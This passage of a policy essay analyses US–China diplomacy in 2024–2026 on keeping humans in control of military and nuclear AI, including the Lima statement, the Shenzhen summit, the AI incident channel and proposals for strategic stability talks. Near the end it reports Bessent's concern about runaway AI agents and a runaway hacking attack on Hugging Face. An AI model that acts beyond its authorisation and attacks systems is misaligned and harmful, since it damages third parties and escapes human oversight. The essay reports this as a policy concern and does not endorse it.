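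Defenders of the statement can answer that governments find it easier to set a norm before anyone has built the system it forbids. If a general later proposed an automated launch system, opponents could point to a commitment by the head of state. The statement also gives diplomats agreed wording, so they can ask each other what "control" and "decision" mean without first arguing over whether the subject belongs on the agenda. Sullivan relied mostly on this last argument, saying the two governments were "building a foundation" for work on nuclear risk, though he was careful not to predict further steps.

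The statement had some substance for China, whose government had stayed out of the Seoul document two months earlier. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) described Lima as the first time China had made such a statement. China's position did change, but without further talks the change produced only a sentence. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan acknowledged that he had no assurance the Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the cited agreement a "big victory" for Biden, which seems too generous.

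The Lima statement can't be verified, as the objection says, but it could still be useful. Governments still repeat the 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won, which is also unverifiable. A pledge like this can't reassure a military planner who assumes the worst, but it can give officials a reason to explain their procedures to each other, which would be useful even if neither side could check every detail. The statement's value therefore depends almost entirely on whether those exchanges follow.

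### Russia and the United Nations

Russia was not part of the Lima statement and has not made a similar one with the United States, though its government has endorsed human control in some form. Its Perimeter system would probably fit a narrow version of the principle, but it is harder to say whether Poseidon would.

Russian diplomats have also resisted work on the subject at the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a general resolution on AI in the military domain, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 100 countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

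The American vote on the General Assembly resolution is discouraging for anyone who hoped that the Lima statement would lead to a wider rule. It suggests that the largest nuclear powers would rather state the principle of human control in their own words than let countries without nuclear weapons define it. The vote doesn't show that the US government had abandoned the principle, because a government can accept it and still object to having the General Assembly apply it to its command systems. Resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding in any case.

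### From Lima to Shenzhen

On 24 September 2026, Xi told Donald Trump at the White House that the two countries should "maintain human control over AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). This is broader than the Lima wording because it covers all AI, but much less precise. The Chinese-language text of the readout, carried by the business news site Yicai, does not mention decisions to use nuclear weapons.

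The list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not repeat the 2024 statement on human control. It includes a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but its only mention of nuclear weapons is Iran's promise not to develop them. The two governments also agreed to build a "relationship of strategic stability". Xi explained this as cooperation, moderate competition and manageable differences, which describes relations in general rather than the balance between nuclear forces.

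Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters reported his remarks, which also appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

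If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers far more than the Lima statement did. A large AI cyberattack on a command network might count as a major military action, and a person would then have to take part in the decision to launch it. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", because an officer who approves a machine's plan without reading it is still involved. Bessent also referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" ones, and did not say what makes an action major.

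The available Chinese accounts don't confirm what he described. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two men, and does not mention military action. Trump gave yet another account on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The remark Sputnik quoted did not refer to the armed forces.

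The leaders may well have discussed what Bessent described, and the Chinese government may have chosen a vaguer public version, as it first did with military AI in Lima before its spokesperson supplied the missing detail within hours. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the evidence for it is mainly the account of Bessent, the US treasury secretary, whereas both governments published the Lima sentence in the same words.

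## Proposals and steps towards a US–China dialogue on AI, cyber and space

The United States and China have discussed nuclear weapons, cyber operations and space several times, but no series of talks on all three has lasted. A Strategic Security Dialogue between diplomats and military officers began in 2011 and lapsed when the Obama administration left office. The first Trump administration started a diplomatic and security dialogue that met twice. The Biden administration's arms control talks with China ended after one round. The US–Russia dialogue was also fragile, but it grew out of decades of treaties that both governments had reasons to preserve. The United States and China have never had a treaty limiting their nuclear forces, so each attempt at dialogue has almost nothing to build on.

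### Chinese objections

China's first objection is that its arsenal is much smaller. By public estimates, it had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, while the US military stockpile held about 3,700. Chinese officials say the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first, and they suspect that nuclear talks would lead to limits that make China's inferiority permanent. This is a good argument against a freeze but a much weaker one against talks on AI in warning systems, because a false alarm is dangerous whatever the size of the arsenal. If anything, a government with fewer missiles has more reason to fear losing them all.

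Chinese officials are also wary of transparency, since secrecy protects the weaker side. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its rival can find and destroy 80. A rival that knows the total can plan its defenses against the remaining 20. If it thinks there may be 200 launchers, it has to worry about 120 and is less likely to attack. But officials could share general rules, such as whether AI is allowed to change an alert level, without revealing how many launchers they have or where they are. Some details would still be risky to share, because a rival that knew exactly who must confirm an order would also know whom to attack.

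A third objection is that, before talks begin, the United States should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise China has made since its first nuclear test in 1964. American officials reply that nobody can verify such a promise and that US allies depend on the threat of first use. AI adds another difficulty, because a government that has made this promise must still judge whether it is under attack. The Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to launch on warning. With such a system, an AI error could lead Chinese leaders to strike first while believing they were retaliating.

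The Chinese government suspended arms control talks in 2024, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. Canceling meetings is an easy way to show displeasure, but a war over Taiwan is also where officers are most likely to misread an attack on a shared satellite, so the talks stop when the two sides most need them. Chinese officials could answer that ending the arms sales would reduce the danger more than any dialogue. Since the US government is unlikely to end them, a useful channel would have to keep operating after further sales.

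### American doubts

American skeptics worry that China would talk for years while it builds more weapons. The Pentagon has projected that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Delay would hurt the United States if it held back weapons or export controls to keep the talks going, but a dialogue doesn't require that. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne.

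A second worry is that the United States would explain its procedures and China would reveal little in return. The US government already publishes far more about its nuclear policy than China does. American diplomats could limit the problem by trading information item by item and stopping when China had nothing to offer. But even one-sided disclosure can be worthwhile, because the United States is safer if Chinese officers know that AI can't launch American missiles.

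The third worry is about losing the lead in AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lonergan (2026) gives the best answer in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, pointing out that the planned dialogue and incident channel would neither restrain innovation in either country nor change the balance of AI power between them. That seems right for an incident channel, but exchanges on testing models are trickier, because a good test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack might also help someone build a model that can.

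### "Strategic stability" as a name for the whole relationship

Like Xi, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun has used "strategic stability" to describe US–China relations in general. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked him whether the new US–China dialogue on AI was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel. He also called exchanges with the United States integral to a constructive "relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

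China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, used almost the same wording at a dinner in New York in November. He listed it among the understandings the two presidents had reached during a year of mutual visits, and called for more cooperation on trade, technology and cultural exchange, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

This usage lets a Chinese official describe talks on AI as part of strategic stability without having agreed to discuss any missiles. An American who understood the phrase in its older sense could easily overestimate what China had agreed to. The broad meaning also allows China to argue that chip controls or arms sales damage strategic stability, even if they leave the nuclear balance unchanged.

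### Proposals from outside government

Chatham House, a research institute in London, has proposed that the American and Chinese governments exchange threat assessments. Each side would explain which of the other's capabilities alarm it and why, much as the American and Russian delegations did in Geneva in July 2021. The exchange could easily cover cyber and space, with Chinese officials raising American operations to disable missiles before launch and American officials raising Chinese attacks on satellites. The delegations would need people who know the military systems involved. The immediate result would be a better understanding of each other's fears, but a frank assessment also risks showing a rival where pressure would work.

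The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, would start the dialogue with incidents. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, including dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The agreement is an imperfect precedent because it didn't prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance plane in 2001, and China canceled the meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But the officers met again in April 2024, whereas the arms control talks did not resume.

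An AI version could review cases in which an autonomous vehicle or a cyber tool behaved unexpectedly, and might produce a set of agreed procedures. It could also cover cyber and space if the governments defined an incident broadly enough. But while two naval crews can both see a near-collision, a fault inside a command system may be visible to only one side, which would have to volunteer the information.

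Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants governments to endorse a wider and more detailed version of the human-control pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima. The drafters would have to settle the questions that the Lima pledge left open, such as whether a leader can approve an automatic launch rule in advance. More detail would make the pledge more useful but harder to agree on. To cover cyber and space, the new version would also need a promise not to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems.

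Track II talks bring together scholars, former officials and retired officers, who can inform governments but can't bind them. Participants can try out wording that a serving official would need permission to mention, which is useful when the official channel is closed. In September 2026, one such dialogue proposed a set of safeguards, which matter only if someone in government takes them up.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative would start with fail-safe reviews, in which each government examines its own protections against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use, including use that follows a false warning. The governments could then compare methods and general lessons while keeping their findings secret. Each review has to cover cyber threats to command systems, and it should cover the satellites that carry warnings and orders. Because no foreigners take part in the review, it avoids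 much of the Chinese objection to transparency, but it also gives a rival little proof that the government has fixed any problems it found.

The fail-safe talks seem the easiest of these to begin, and the exchange of threat assessments is the closest to a strategic stability dialogue. An incident forum would probably help most in a crisis, if officials had already used it often enough to trust what they heard.

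### The official steps of 2026

The governments instead put AI into their trade talks. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xi came to Washington in September. On 20 September, four days before the White House summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to Lonergan, Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

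China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. The ministry's spokesperson said He and Bessent led their respective sides, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

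The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. It is meant for exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI". The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name and one preposition. The United States promised the next exchange "by" November and China promised it "in" November. Both called it the "next" exchange, presumably because they counted the New York meeting as the first.

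On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", the Straits Times reported. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

### What remains unknown about the SI Dialogue

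It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Reuters report of Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit, carried by AsiaOne, mentions no session of the SI Dialogue. Abiri's (2026) commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, still described the next exchange as set for that month. The leaders' own conversation may have served as the exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

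The trigger for an alert is just as vague, as Bessent has spoken of "serious incidents" without defining them. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

In September he told CNBC that he wanted protocols on runaway AI agents and on non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also mentioned a runaway hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which he blamed on OpenAI's management. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese company in the same way, officials in Beijing would want to know whether the US government had ordered it. A quick message from Washington could help, but only if those officials believed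 it.

In a more specific 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if they found signs of interference with those systems or related communications. The promise applied when such an event could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI channel could adopt these conditions with few changes. Officials would then report a manipulated warning or a disabled communications link without first having to agree whether AI had caused it.

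No public statement places nuclear command on the agenda of the SI Dialogue. Keeping human judgment "in command" of AI could cover nuclear command, as could an understanding on major military actions, but Bessent's examples mostly concern companies' models and criminals. Cyber is clearly within the dialogue's scope, but neither government has named space as a topic.

### The three-power declaration

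The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November does address nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and limits on international courts. In the fourth, the presidents repeat the 1985 principle on nuclear war and announce that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

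The declaration doesn't mention AI, cyber operations or space. It gives no date for the dialogue and names nobody to lead it. The opening paragraph commits the three presidents to "maintaining strategic stability", but doesn't specify whether the term refers to the nuclear balance or has the broader Chinese meaning.

Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the nuclear passage as a recycled vow from 1985. That is fair to the first half of the passage, but the second half contains a new Chinese promise to join nuclear talks with the two larger powers. China has long resisted such talks, so the promise could matter, though so far it is only a promise.

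### How these channels compare with a strategic stability dialogue

Lonergan argues that the SI Dialogue and the incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control, since they include no means of verification or enforcement. By that standard, they succeed if officials get useful information early enough to act on it, even though neither country has given up a weapon or a model.

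The SI Dialogue differs from a strategic stability dialogue mainly in who attends and what they discuss, since neither has to produce arms control. The SI Dialogue has a mandate from the presidents, and its leads, Bessent and He, are senior enough to reach them quickly, but both are economic officials. Neither government has announced any working groups, or a delegation as broad as the one the United States sent to the 2021 talks with Russia. A treasury secretary can arrange a warning about a runaway commercial model, but military officers are needed to explain how an early-warning center handles a doubtful alarm.

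The three-power dialogue, by contrast, has nuclear risk on its agenda but nothing in its mandate about AI. It also has no announced delegations or schedule. Officials could therefore discuss AI in one channel and nuclear weapons in another without discussing AI in nuclear command. The simplest remedy would be to send some of the same military experts to both.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, stress the need for a habit of talking, and the AI dialogue's link to trade could help build one. Both governments want their economic talks to continue, which may protect the AI dialogue from the next quarrel over Taiwan. But the link also ties the dialogue to the tariff truce, whose future Trump and Xi still have to settle, probably when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too.
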